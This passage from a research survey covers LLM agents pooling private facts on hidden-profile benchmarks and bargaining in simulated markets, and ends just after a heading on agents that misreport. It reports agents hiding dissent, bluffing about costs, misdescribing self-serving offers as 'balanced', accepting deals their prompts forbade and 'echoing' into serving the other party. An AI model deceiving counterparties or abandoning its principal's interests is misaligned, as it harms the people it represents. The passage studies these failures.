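Letting the agents talk for longer did not consistently raise their scores. On the same three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 10.8% after five rounds, 23.3% after fifteen and 13.3% after twenty. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but with so few tasks the drop after fifteen rounds could be chance.

Larger groups did worse, scoring 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four and 2.3% with seven. The exact figures mean little, because each group size had its own tasks and each size above four had only five tasks. But one would expect scores to fall, because every private fact is necessary and a larger group has more of them. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of stating its fact, all the facts are stated 51% of the time with three agents and 21% of the time with seven. Adding agents whose facts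 overlap might improve scores.

Instructions made more difference. Asking the agents to be cooperative or to reason step by step left GPT-4.1's score between 20% and 24%. Telling them that their information differed raised it to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. An operator can add either of these last two instructions in a sentence, so there is little excuse for not making cooperating agents aware that their information differs. Both scores are still well below 73.3%. This may be partly because the benchmark's standard prompt asks agents to keep each message to one or two sentences, which discourages them from listing what they know.

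### Where the facts get lost

A group could fail because nobody states the decisive facts or because the agents reason badly once they hear them. To find out which, Li and colleagues took 18 of the tasks and automatically added everything each agent knew to its opening message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models and facts were the same, so the agents had been capable of the reasoning but had failed to bring the facts into the discussion.

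In a separate test, the team added a "secretary", an agent that summarised the discussion after every round. GPT-4.1 then reached only 24.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.3%. The summaries evidently helped Gemini make better use of the facts the agents stated, though they could not include facts that nobody had stated.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, confirmed the diagnosis with a different method. They let agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely, then asked a separate copy of the same model to decide. When given a list of all the facts, the copy was right in 62% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When given the full transcript of the discussion, it was right in only 22% to 34%, and every model scored lower than it did with no notes. The transcripts presumably lowered scores because they repeated the misleading shared facts and recorded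 agents agreeing with one another.

Smaller models also have some trouble with the reasoning. Imel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 91% when given only the private facts and about 70% when also given the shared facts. The misleading shared facts still influenced its answers somewhat, even when it had all the facts.

The diagnosis also depends on the tasks being easy to reason about. A HiddenBench agent typically has five short facts, four shared and one private. *Silo-Bench* (2026) instead divides data among agents that must compute something from all of it, such as a sorted list. Across 54 configurations, the agents found suitable patterns for passing messages but still failed to produce correct joint results, a problem that forcing them to disclose everything would not fix.

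### Why agents keep quiet

An agent with a decisive fact may also keep its disagreement to itself. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, modelled this as two competing processes. An agent that privately disagrees with the majority it sees either goes along in public or states its own view. If it goes along, it may adopt the majority's answer privately too. Visible disagreement instead prompts agents to reconsider, which on balance leads them towards the right answer.

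Let c be the rate at which dissenting agents go along in public, a the chance that those agents also change their private answer, and γ the net rate at which open disagreement corrects mistakes. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the small minority who are right is multiplied in each round by

growth = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). Suppose γ is 0.2 and a is 0.3, so the threshold is 0.4. If agents hide their dissent a quarter of the time, the minority grows by 7.5% a round. If they hide it half the time, it shrinks by 5% a round and eventually disappears. Doubling a to 0.6 lowers the threshold to 0.25, so a group whose agents are more easily persuaded by their own public statements needs more open dissent to recover.

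To estimate these rates, the researchers asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once in public and once with a promise that nobody would see it. They do not assume that the private answer is what the model believes. Across nine models, groups gained less from discussion the further their rate of hidden dissent exceeded the threshold. The pattern held on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but was unclear on a set of multi-step questions. Asking agents to answer honestly reduced hidden dissent, and asking them to value cohesion increased it.

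When Mansuri's team forced agents to always follow the majority, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. Forcing them never to follow it increased the gain for only one of the four models tested, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave much the same answer in public and in private. Telling such models to speak up will not help much, because they no longer disagree by the time they speak.

### Changing the rules of discussion

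Li and colleagues also tested a simple two-stage procedure. In the exchange stage, which lasts two rounds, each agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the decide stage, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and what remains uncertain, then votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

On the 18 tasks, this procedure raised GPT-4.1's score from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 4.3% to 74.3%. The sample may exaggerate the gain, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.0% on the full benchmark under ordinary discussion. The procedure also suits these tasks unusually well. An agent that has five facts and must state one or two in each of two rounds can share two to four of them, but an agent with five hundred documents would have to know which facts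 mattered. Even so, the procedure takes little effort to try and improved all three models.

Appointing dissenters had less consistent effects. Li's team told some of the agents in a group of four to take an adversarial stance:

- One dissenter raised GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 49.2%, but further dissenters lowered the score again.
- GPT-4.1 Mini did best, at 58.3%, when all four agents were dissenters.
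- GPT-5 Mini scored zero without dissenters and 36.1% with two or three.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.9% to 30.6% with a single dissenter.

Gemini was already pooling its facts well on these tasks, and the dissenter seems to have disrupted that. Operators would therefore need to test a dissenter with the model they plan to use before relying on one. The exchange stage instead requires every agent to find one objection, but no agent has to keep arguing a side.

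Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, go further and let a controller run the discussion. In every round, each agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. From these reports and the transcript, the controller estimates how uncertain and divided the group is, whether the last message added new evidence, and whether the group has become confident too early. It then chooses one of four interventions:

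- challenge the leading answer
- ask an agent to explain its disagreement
- ask for a fact that nobody has shared
- invite an agent that has said little to contribute

The agent furthest from the group's view handles challenges and explanations, and the one that has spoken least handles the other two. Before committing, the system tries every possible intervention from the same point in the discussion. If the controller's choice does worse than the best alternative by more than a threshold set from earlier discussions, the system replaces it. The method gives a statistical guarantee of how often the controller's choices will stay within that threshold. The guarantee covers single steps and does not extend to the correctness of the final answer.

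Across 12 models on HiddenBench, the best version of the controller averaged 83%, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns. It used fixed rules and beat both a trained neural network and an LLM in the same role. Performance fell most when the controller no longer invited quiet agents to speak. These results are encouraging for operators because simple rules about whom to ask are easier to inspect than another model's judgement.

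Babu and colleagues also found that controlled discussion beat the full-information baseline for 11 of the 12 models, by an average of 13 points. This is consistent with the proof that a network of agents cannot outperform an ideal decision-maker with all its evidence, because real models overlook things in a long list of facts, and a staged discussion can draw their attention to them. The comparison also favors the controller, because the agents with full information had no discussion. Testing four interventions in a group of four takes four draft messages and sixteen new sets of probability estimates per round, so a fairer test would give the fully informed agent a similar amount of computation.

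### Whether stronger models pool better

In August 2026 Anthropic published results from its own hidden-profile test. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. In 400 episodes per model, a majority of the group voted for the right option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time with the other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time. Every model except Mythos 5 did worse than tossing one coin for the whole group, which would be right half the time.

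Anthropic concluded that performance on these tasks rises with model intelligence. Li and colleagues had concluded that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicts group performance. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies agree about solo accuracy. All of Anthropic's models were close to perfect when working alone, so their solo scores could not have predicted which one would reach 85%.

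Another difference is that Anthropic tested only its own models, while HiddenBench covers four families. Capability may matter more within a family than between families. On HiddenBench, the three Gemini 2.5 models scored 39.4%, 55.0% and 67.1%, from least to most capable. But OpenAI's GPT-5 models did not do substantially better than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

Mansuri and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their experiments, models that reason at length before answering tended to share the evidence that supported their own choice and hold back the rest. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model that does not reason this way, used evidence less well but brought up more of the decisive facts and gained more from the discussion. Switching reasoning off in the stronger models also increased their gains. Those models were less likely to hide dissent, but more likely to adopt a majority answer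 once they had gone along with it.

Mythos 5 achieved a much better result without a special procedure. Anthropic's test doesn't establish whether this came from general capability or from something specific in the model's training, and a single good result is weak evidence of a trend. Anthropic says that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence. For now, operators should test a model in a team before choosing it for one.

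### Training agents to pool what they know

Developers can also train models to share information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with an artificial task. A team picks the best of four options from a table of ratings, and each agent sees only part of the table. Because the table is simple, a program can calculate exactly how much each message helps. If a message sharing a rating raises the probability of the right option from a quarter to a half for two listeners, it earns two bits of credit, one for each doubling. Repeating something that everyone knows earns nothing, and inventing a rating is penalized. Agents also earn credit for asking useful questions and using the answers.

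The training also improved results on HiddenBench, which the models had not seen. Qwen3-8B improved from 64.2% to 75.0%, and the share of private facts its agents disclosed rose from 68.5% to 74.3%. Rewarding only the team's final answer produced a smaller gain, to 67.3%. However, a check of conversations on several tasks found that an agent withheld information in 18.5% of them before training and 18.7% after. Agents improved more clearly at asking for clarification, checking the answer and taking account of what other agents said.

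HiddenBench results also depend heavily on the details of the test. Chen and colleagues measured untrained Qwen3-8B at 64.2%, while Babu's team reported 14.9% for the same model under turn-taking discussion. Differences in prompts and discussion rules probably explain the gap. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more informative than comparisons between studies.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trained groups on hidden-profile tasks over five generations and compared each generation with independent agents that had the same total budget. The independent agents scored about 65% by a generous standard that gave them credit if any one of them was right. The fifth generation of trained groups beat them by 23 points. An agent from the trained groups was right less than 18% of the time when working alone, so the agents still needed one another's facts and had not simply learned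 to guess the answers to this kind of puzzle.

### Tasks closer to ordinary work

*Autonomous Agents for Collaborative Task under Information Asymmetry* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of this work, presented a system called iAgents. Each person in a social network has an agent that can access only that person's information, and the agents exchange what their users know to finish a task. Unlike the agents in a hidden profile, they start by assuming that others have information they lack, and a procedure called InfoNav steers their conversation towards useful information. In a network of 140 people with 588 relationships, agents talked for more than 30 turns, searched nearly 70,000 messages and completed tasks within three minutes. The agents could therefore pool information across a sizeable network, but these figures don't measure how often they were right or how much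 they passed on unnecessarily.

In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested teams on 180 planning problems in which nobody had arranged the shared facts to mislead. In one kind, two agents plan a menu, and each has only some of the information about the ingredients and the guests' tastes. In another, a leader and two workers divide up jobs such as preparing a campsite, and each knows its own resources. Each plan is scored as a percentage of the best possible result, and a plan that breaks the constraints scores zero.

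When the information for the menu was numerical, GPT-5.1 teams scored 95.6 and a single agent with all the facts scored 96.7, so dividing the facts lowered the score by only 1.1 points. When the guests' tastes were described in ordinary language, the team's score fell to 56.0, while the single agent's fell only to 90.7. Agents evidently copy numbers to each other more reliably than they convey what a description implies.

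In the job-allocation problems, the researchers also gave every member of a team all the facts and let them discuss. This separates the benefit of discussion from the harm of dividing the facts.

| Model | Team with divided facts | One agent with all the facts | Team in which everyone has all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
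| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

For all four models, discussion helped when every agent had all the facts, and dividing the facts lowered the team's score. A team with divided facts beat a single agent only if discussion helped more than the division hurt. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 teams did not beat a single agent. GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1 mini teams scored slightly higher than one, but the differences could be due to chance. With a calculator and a solver, GPT-4.1 mini teams scored clearly higher, at 68.0 against 44.8. Wang and colleagues examined individual cases and found that discussion let agents notice and correct errors.

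An operator who is free to share the facts can have both benefits, at the price of longer contexts and more computation.

### What hidden profiles leave out

Every hidden profile is designed so that pooling the facts changes the answer. The 30.1% on HiddenBench is therefore not an estimate of how often real teams of agents go wrong. Many real decisions would be the same if half the facts stayed private, and nobody has measured how often sharing them would change the decision.

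Disclosure also does no harm in these tasks. Forcing every agent to reveal everything is the most effective remedy on HiddenBench, but it would be unacceptable if the facts were medical records or a customer's budget, as the part on privacy tests explains. The facts are also true, so an agent that learned to defer to any lone informant would do well on a hidden profile but badly in Anthropic's separate test with an informant that lies.

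A less obvious limitation of HiddenBench is that the facts given to only one agent are always the helpful ones. An agent could therefore do well by ignoring whatever everyone knows and trusting whatever only one agent has mentioned. Imel and colleagues built a benchmark called CrossProfile to test that shortcut. It has 60 decisions, such as which supplier should provide a hospital's scanners. Each comes in eight versions that contain the same facts but differ in which agents receive them. Some versions give the misleading facts to everyone and each helpful fact to a single agent, as in a hidden profile, and others do the reverse or mix the two.

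The researchers had a program keep the facts that the fewest agents had stated and pass them to a model for a decision. The model was right at least 90% of the time when the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, but between 18% and 40% of the time when the reverse was true. Averaged over all the versions, the rule did no better than keeping facts at random. Keeping only the relevant facts was not a safe rule either, because the misleading facts were relevant too. For example, a supplier may have passed every safety inspection but taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls.

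Labels showing which agents had stated each fact also affected the decisions. In the versions that resembled a hidden profile, removing the labels raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points, because the models had been giving extra weight to facts that several agents had stated. When the widely shared facts were the helpful ones, removing the labels lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by about 11 points. The extra weight was unjustified in both cases, because the experimenters had given the same sentence to four agents. In a real team, four agents that report the same thing may have checked it separately or all read the same document, and the labels do not show which.

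## Experiments in bargaining and markets

An operator who is free to reveal all the facts to agents with a shared goal can usually improve the result by doing so. But if the agents are bargaining for different principals, revealing a fact can also change what each side demands. To measure this effect, researchers have set up markets in which LLM agents trade with one another.

### Three markets and three levels of disclosure

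In the most direct test, Erdogan and colleagues put ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI into three simple markets. They told each agent to maximise its own gain and changed only what the agents knew about each other. In the main experiments, copies of the same model traded with each other.

| Market | Least disclosure | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap goods | Own values only | Also the other agent's ranking of the goods | Also the other agent's exact values |
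| A buyer and a seller haggle over one item | Own value or cost only | Also confirmation that some price would suit both | Also the other agent's exact value or cost |
| Three buyers and three sellers submit prices in an auction | Own value or cost only | Also a ranking of the buyers by value and of the sellers by cost | Also everyone's exact values and costs |

The researchers know every agent's real values, so they can calculate the best possible result in each market. Candidate quality is the score of the best workable offer that either agent made, realised performance is the score of the final outcome, and the realisation gap is the difference between them. If one agent proposes the best possible exchange but the two settle on one worth 70% as much, candidate quality is 100%, realised performance is 70% and the gap is 30 percentage points. A large gap means that the agents proposed a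 good deal but didn't complete it, while low candidate quality means that they never proposed one.

### Swapping goods

Suppose Agent A has three apples and one pear, and Agent B has one apple and three pears. A values an apple at 45 and a pear at 55, while B values an apple at 95 and a pear at 5. If they swap three apples for three pears, A gains 30 and B gains 270. This total of 300 is the most they can gain together. But A would do better by offering one apple for three pears. A would then gain 120 and B would gain 80, for a total of 200.

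Here, agent A needs to know only how B ranks the two fruits to find the best exchange. If A knows that B prefers apples, it knows that every one-for-one swap helps both of them. B's exact values would also show A that B would still gain by giving up three pears for one apple. Erdogan's team calls a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain while lowering the other agent's gain and the total.

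Full disclosure, in which agents knew each other's exact values rather than only their rankings, lowered total gains for some models and raised them for others. GPT-6 Sol agents fell from 97.7% of the possible gains with rankings to 90.8% with exact values, and GPT-5.1 agents fell from 97.2% to 88.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 agents rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna agents from 68.9% to 79.0%. The first two models had already achieved nearly all the possible gains with rankings, so knowing the exact values could do little except help one agent take more, while the other two had been missing good trades.

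The offers partly support this explanation. In markets where B had more scope to extract, GPT-6 Sol agents made an average of 1.50 extractive counteroffers per negotiation with full disclosure, up from 0.63 with rankings. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%. But extractive offers do not always lower the total. GPT-6 Luna agents also made more of them with full disclosure, yet their total gains rose because they found better trades.

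Some offers came with misleading descriptions. One GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised the agent's own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent could check this claim because it had the exact values. It objected, and the two agreed on a more even deal.

### Haggling over one price

In the haggling market, the price p only divides the gains from trade between a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c. The researchers therefore score how evenly it does so:

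score = 4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)²

If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, a price of 60 gives each side a gain of 20. The score is then 4 × 20 × 20 / 1,600, or 1, the maximum. At a price of 70, the buyer gains 10 and the seller 30, and the score is 0.75. At 79 it is about 0.10, and if they do not agree it is 0. Moderate inequality lowers the score only a little, so a very low average means that many negotiations failed or that the deals were extremely one-sided.

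With a limit of six messages, full disclosure improved the average score for seven of the ten models. GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.83 with full disclosure, up from 0.71 when it knew only that a deal was possible. But GPT-5.1's average fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17.

Whether full disclosure improved the results of Grok 4.7's agents depends on the measure. They reached agreement 80% of the time with coarse disclosure and every time with full disclosure, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, the score a split of about 96 to 4 would get. An operator who wants every worthwhile deal to close would consider this an improvement, but a principal whose agent received the 4% would not.

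The agent that made the first offer usually got the larger share. With a limit of two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or refuse. A proposer who knows the worst price the other side would accept can then demand nearly everything, and GPT-5.1 did. Between coarse and full disclosure, its seller's share rose from 68.8% to 97.3% when the seller went first, and fell from 27.4% to 0.4% when the seller had to respond. People in similar experiments often reject such offers, even at a cost to themselves.

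Longer negotiations made the shares more even for most models. For Claude Opus 5.5 with full disclosure, the average score among agreements rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six. Grok 4.7's shares remained lopsided, with sellers taking 98.7% when they started the negotiation and 17.4% when they did not.

Every message limit was an even number, so the agent that started could also make the last offer, and the experiment can't separate the advantage of going first from that of making the last offer. GPT-5.1 appears to have used the last offer. With full disclosure, it made an offer at the last opportunity in 17 of 30 negotiations, and in 13 of those it asked for more than it had before. With coarse disclosure, it made such an offer in 5 of 30 and raised its demand in 2 of those.

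Exact information was especially helpful when the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's value was small. In one negotiation, the cost was 35, the value was 41.4, and each agent knew only that some price would work for both. The seller asked for 70, the buyer offered 32, the seller came down to 55, and the buyer accepted, even though it had recommended rejecting the offer in its private explanation. The buyer would have lost 13.6, but a safeguard in the software blocked the sale. Both agents were Claude Sonnet 5, which tried to accept a loss-making offer 13 times in 180 negotiations with least or coarse disclosure and never in 90 with full disclosure.

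Bluffing also destroyed some of these small gains. In another negotiation, a seller with a cost of 22.4 told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer, whose value was 26.6, inferred that the cost was probably above 25 and raised its offer to 26. The seller refused that too, so neither gained anything.

### Auctions

Disclosure did the most harm in the auctions. Each buyer submits one bid and each seller submits one asking price, all at the same time, and they cannot revise them. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

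Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. If neither knows the other's figure and both are cautious, the buyer might bid 70 and the seller might ask 50. They trade at the midpoint, 60, and each gains 20. If they know each other's figures, the buyer may bid 55 and the seller may ask 65, each hoping to keep most of the gain. Either price would have been acceptable to the other side, but the bid is below the asking price, so they do not trade and lose the combined gain of 40.

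The table gives the gains that five of the models achieved, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Full disclosure lowered the gains of nine of the ten models, all except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, since they would have produced over 99% of the possible gains if every pair had traded. The losses came almost entirely from pairs in which the buyer bid less than the seller asked. Under full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their costs whichever model they ran on, and buyers bid further below their values on every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

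The agents missed more trades in markets where the smallest gain from any worthwhile trade was large. Where that gain was small, several models completed more trades with full disclosure, presumably because the agents could see that they had no room to overreach. Two of the models lost about a third of the available gains to incompatible prices, which theory allows for even under full information.

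### More goods, more talk and mixed models

The trading results reversed when the agents had more goods to exchange. With ten goods, trading away everything that each agent has more of achieves only 43% to 72% of the maximum, so the agents have to work out which goods to keep out of the trade. All ten models made better offers with exact values than with rankings, and nine achieved higher total gains, while GPT-6 Sol's total gains were nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% with rankings to 80.4% with exact values. The evidence for the reversal comes from six basic markets, each run twice with the goods' names swapped. Adding goods also changed how much the agents could extract from each other, so complexity may not be the only cause.

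Agents can make up for some missing information by talking to each other. Raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 points when its agents began with only their own values, and by 2.8 points when they began with full information. An operator may therefore be able to withhold each agent's exact values from the others and let the agents reveal what they need to as they talk.

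The researchers also paired four of the models with one another. In auctions, all six combinations did worse with full disclosure than with rankings, by 4.9 to 14.6 points. This included the combinations with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had benefited from full disclosure when trading with copies of itself. In trading, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points from full disclosure, depending on the type of market, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in two of the three types. An operator of an open marketplace can't choose which models take part, so it would need to test a disclosure policy on mixtures of them.

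### Giving the facts to a mediator

Erdogan and colleagues also tried giving the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model instructed to maximise the two agents' total gains. The mediator proposed a single trade, which each agent privately accepted or rejected. In 30 two-good markets, four models came close to the maximum total gains when the mediator had both sides' exact values. But when self-interested agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did better with rankings than with exact values.

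When the mediator had only rankings, or no information about the agents' values, direct negotiation produced higher gains than mediation, because the agents could learn from each other's offers while the mediator had a single attempt.

The comparison changed the objective and the rules as well as who had the information, so it does not isolate the effect of giving the information to a mediator. The mediator also received the true values, so the experiment did not test whether real principals would report theirs honestly.

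### When only one side is informed

Private information about a counterparty does not help an agent that cannot use it. In some of the haggling markets, Erdogan's team gave exact figures to the seller alone. When negotiations had two messages and the seller went first, sellers run by all ten models gained more than with coarse disclosure. When the buyer went first, sellers run by nine of the models gained the same or less, because they could only accept or refuse the buyer's offer.

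Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, varied one side's knowledge in smaller steps. A supplier and a purchaser each name a price for up to ten rounds, with the supplier going first, and they have a deal if their prices match. The supplier knows its cost and the purchaser knows the most it can pay. The supplier's additional knowledge has four levels:

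- nothing about the purchaser
- a vague hint that the purchaser is in a hurry
- confirmation that the purchaser is in a hurry and has no other supplier
- all of that, plus the most the purchaser can pay

The researchers ran all four levels with a supplier's cost of 40 and a purchaser's limit of 120, and again with a cost of 70 and a limit of 150, so there was always 80 to divide. They ran each of the eight conditions three times. Their exploitation index is the supplier's share of the gains, (p − c)/(m − c), where p is the price, c is the supplier's cost and m is the purchaser's limit.

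The index was highest when the supplier knew the purchaser's limit, reaching 0.56 with the lower figures and 0.68 with the higher ones. Those values correspond to prices of about 85 and 124, compared with 80 and 110 for an even split. A 56% share is close to equal and much less than the 97% that GPT-5.1 took in Erdogan's two-message game, although the paper presents the result as exploitation. The purchaser could make counteroffers for ten rounds, which may have protected it.

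The effect was also uneven. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share with one set of figures and raised it with the other. With the higher figures, confirming that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no alternative reduced the agreement rate to almost zero. Huang and colleagues describe this as market failure, but with three runs per condition, the drop could easily be chance. They also note that their data do not establish which set of runs belongs to which condition. The experiment is evidence that one-sided knowledge can help a supplier, but it can't show how the advantage grows with each additional fact.

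Knowing the other side's preferences does not guarantee a better deal either. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that bargained over several attributes of a deal at once. Agents that received their partner's preferences described them accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably achieve better outcomes. They often conceded what the partner wanted without asking for something they valued in return. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than either side's real priorities did. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in exchange for each concession made individual messages look more strategic, but did not make the final deals more efficient.

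These results fit together if how well an agent uses a fact depends on how simple the calculation is. When only a price is being negotiated, an agent that knows the other side's limit knows how far to push. With several attributes, an agent has to find concessions that matter little to it and a lot to its partner, and then insist on getting something in return.

### Some models bargain much better than others

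Hiding each side's limit from the other does not protect an agent that bargains badly. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations over goods from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against all five models, including itself. Neither side knew the other's reservation price, and in a third of the cases no price would have suited both. Agents made binding offers through a separate tool, so the researchers could tell offers from prices mentioned in conversation.

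Sellers posted the first price and captured most of the gains in nearly every pairing. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded quickly enough to close 95.6% of the worthwhile deals, and it kept 77.0% of the gains in those deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer. It gave up about two-thirds of its remaining room in each round and kept 24.3% of the gains. Despite these concessions, it closed only 86.4% of the worthwhile deals, the fewest of any model in either role.

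The buyer's share of the gains ranged from 61.8%, when o3 bought from DeepSeek-V3, to 11.6%, when Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from o3. In the earlier example, where the buyer would pay up to $1,000 and the seller would accept as little as $700, the buyer would keep about $185 in the first case and about $35 in the second. The choice of models alone can therefore move about half of the gains from one principal to the other, even if neither principal's limit leaks.

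A stronger counterparty also got some agents to accept deals they should have refused. When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%, although their prompts prohibited it. o3 never sold at a loss. A program that blocks any deal outside the principal's limit, like the safeguard in Erdogan's experiment, would prevent these losses whichever model is bargaining.

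Training a good all-round bargainer proved difficult. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen3 models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for their results against GPT-4.1 then restored the deal rate but reversed some of the improvement in their share. The researchers blame a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from an unwise acceptance.

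MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents did better in an international negotiation competition at MIT. This finding and the poor results of accommodating buyers may both be correct, because Bergemann's team measured prices and concessions, and an agent can be friendly in tone and still concede slowly.

Haggling also takes time, which a deal rate does not measure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared LLM agents bargaining over supply-chain contracts with ideal Bayesian bargainers. The LLM agents reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and realised 95.4% of the possible gains, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the ideal bargainers. After losses from delay, the LLM agents retained 66.2% of the possible gains and the ideal bargainers 96.4%.

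### Agents that change sides

An agent that has its principal's private information may stop using it on the principal's behalf. *Echoing* describes conversations in which an agent takes on the role of the agent it is talking to. In one example, a customer's agent that was booking a hotel room began to talk as if it worked for the hotel. The hotel's agent did not correct it and accepted a package that the customer's agent proposed.

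The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations about hotel bookings, car sales, supply contracts and medical consultations. In the three commercial settings, the rate of echoing ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents. About 93% of all conversations still ended in a completed transaction, so an operator who tracked only the completion rate would miss the problem.

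The obvious remedies had limited effects. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for other models, and additional reasoning made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash still echoed in about two-thirds of conversations when its prompt stated that it represented only the customer. Echoing began at about the eighth turn on average, but reminding agents of their roles every few turns disrupted the conversation. The best remedy was to have agents state their role in a separate field of each reply, which reduced echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested.

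Another language model, GPT-4o, identified the cases of echoing and agreed with human reviewers on 91.1% of a sample of 150. An error rate of almost 9% hardly matters for a model that echoes most of the time, but it makes the lowest rates, such as the 2% to 10% for GPT-5, harder to interpret.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the weakest buyer in Bergemann's tournament and one of the models most prone to echoing. A buyer's agent that adopted the seller's perspective would also concede quickly, so one weakness may explain both results, though neither study tested this.

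### Finding someone to trade with

The bargaining experiments assign each agent a counterparty, but in most markets an agent must also find a business that sells what its principal wants. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay. A customer's agent might need a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It doesn't know which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget.

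Agents could be very useful in a market where businesses may not list everything they offer. A person would have to telephone each business to find out, while an agent can question many at once with little effort. The models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally. Results worsened sharply as the market grew.

All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. If ten restaurants could meet a request and the agent takes the first to reply, the other nine's knowledge of their menus and prices doesn't affect the choice. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Bansal and colleagues tested models available in 2025, and newer ones may compare more offers.

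### Known values and selfish instructions

Most of these findings rest on few runs. The margins of error in Erdogan's results reflect differences between markets, not how much one model's answers vary if it faces the same market again. All the main runs used the models' low reasoning setting. An agent that reasoned for longer might notice that the other side was also about to overreach, or it might overreach more skilfully.

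The markets were also very small, with three buyers and three sellers, so an agent that named a greedy price had few rivals to take the trade instead. In theory, losses from private information shrink as more traders join, and competition might similarly limit the losses from disclosure. Nobody has repeated the auctions with hundreds of agents to test this.

The agents' instructions were unusually selfish. In the haggling market, the prompt stated that there was no additional reward for agreement, equality or the other agent's gain. A real principal may want to deal with the same supplier again, or may dislike pressing people for the best possible price. Repeated dealings could make agents more moderate, but they also let sellers collude on prices, as the next part explains.

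In the experiments above, each agent knew exactly what its principal wanted. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees used agents to trade books after a five-minute chat about their tastes. An agent's ranking of the books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. Sharing more with each other could not have solved this, since neither agent had the missing information.

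## Experiments on lying, collusion and conflict between agents

Sellers in the bargaining experiments sometimes bluffed about their costs, which a sensible buyer would expect. Agents also mislead their own teammates, which have less reason to be suspicious and may have no way to check what they are told.

### A relay that misreports

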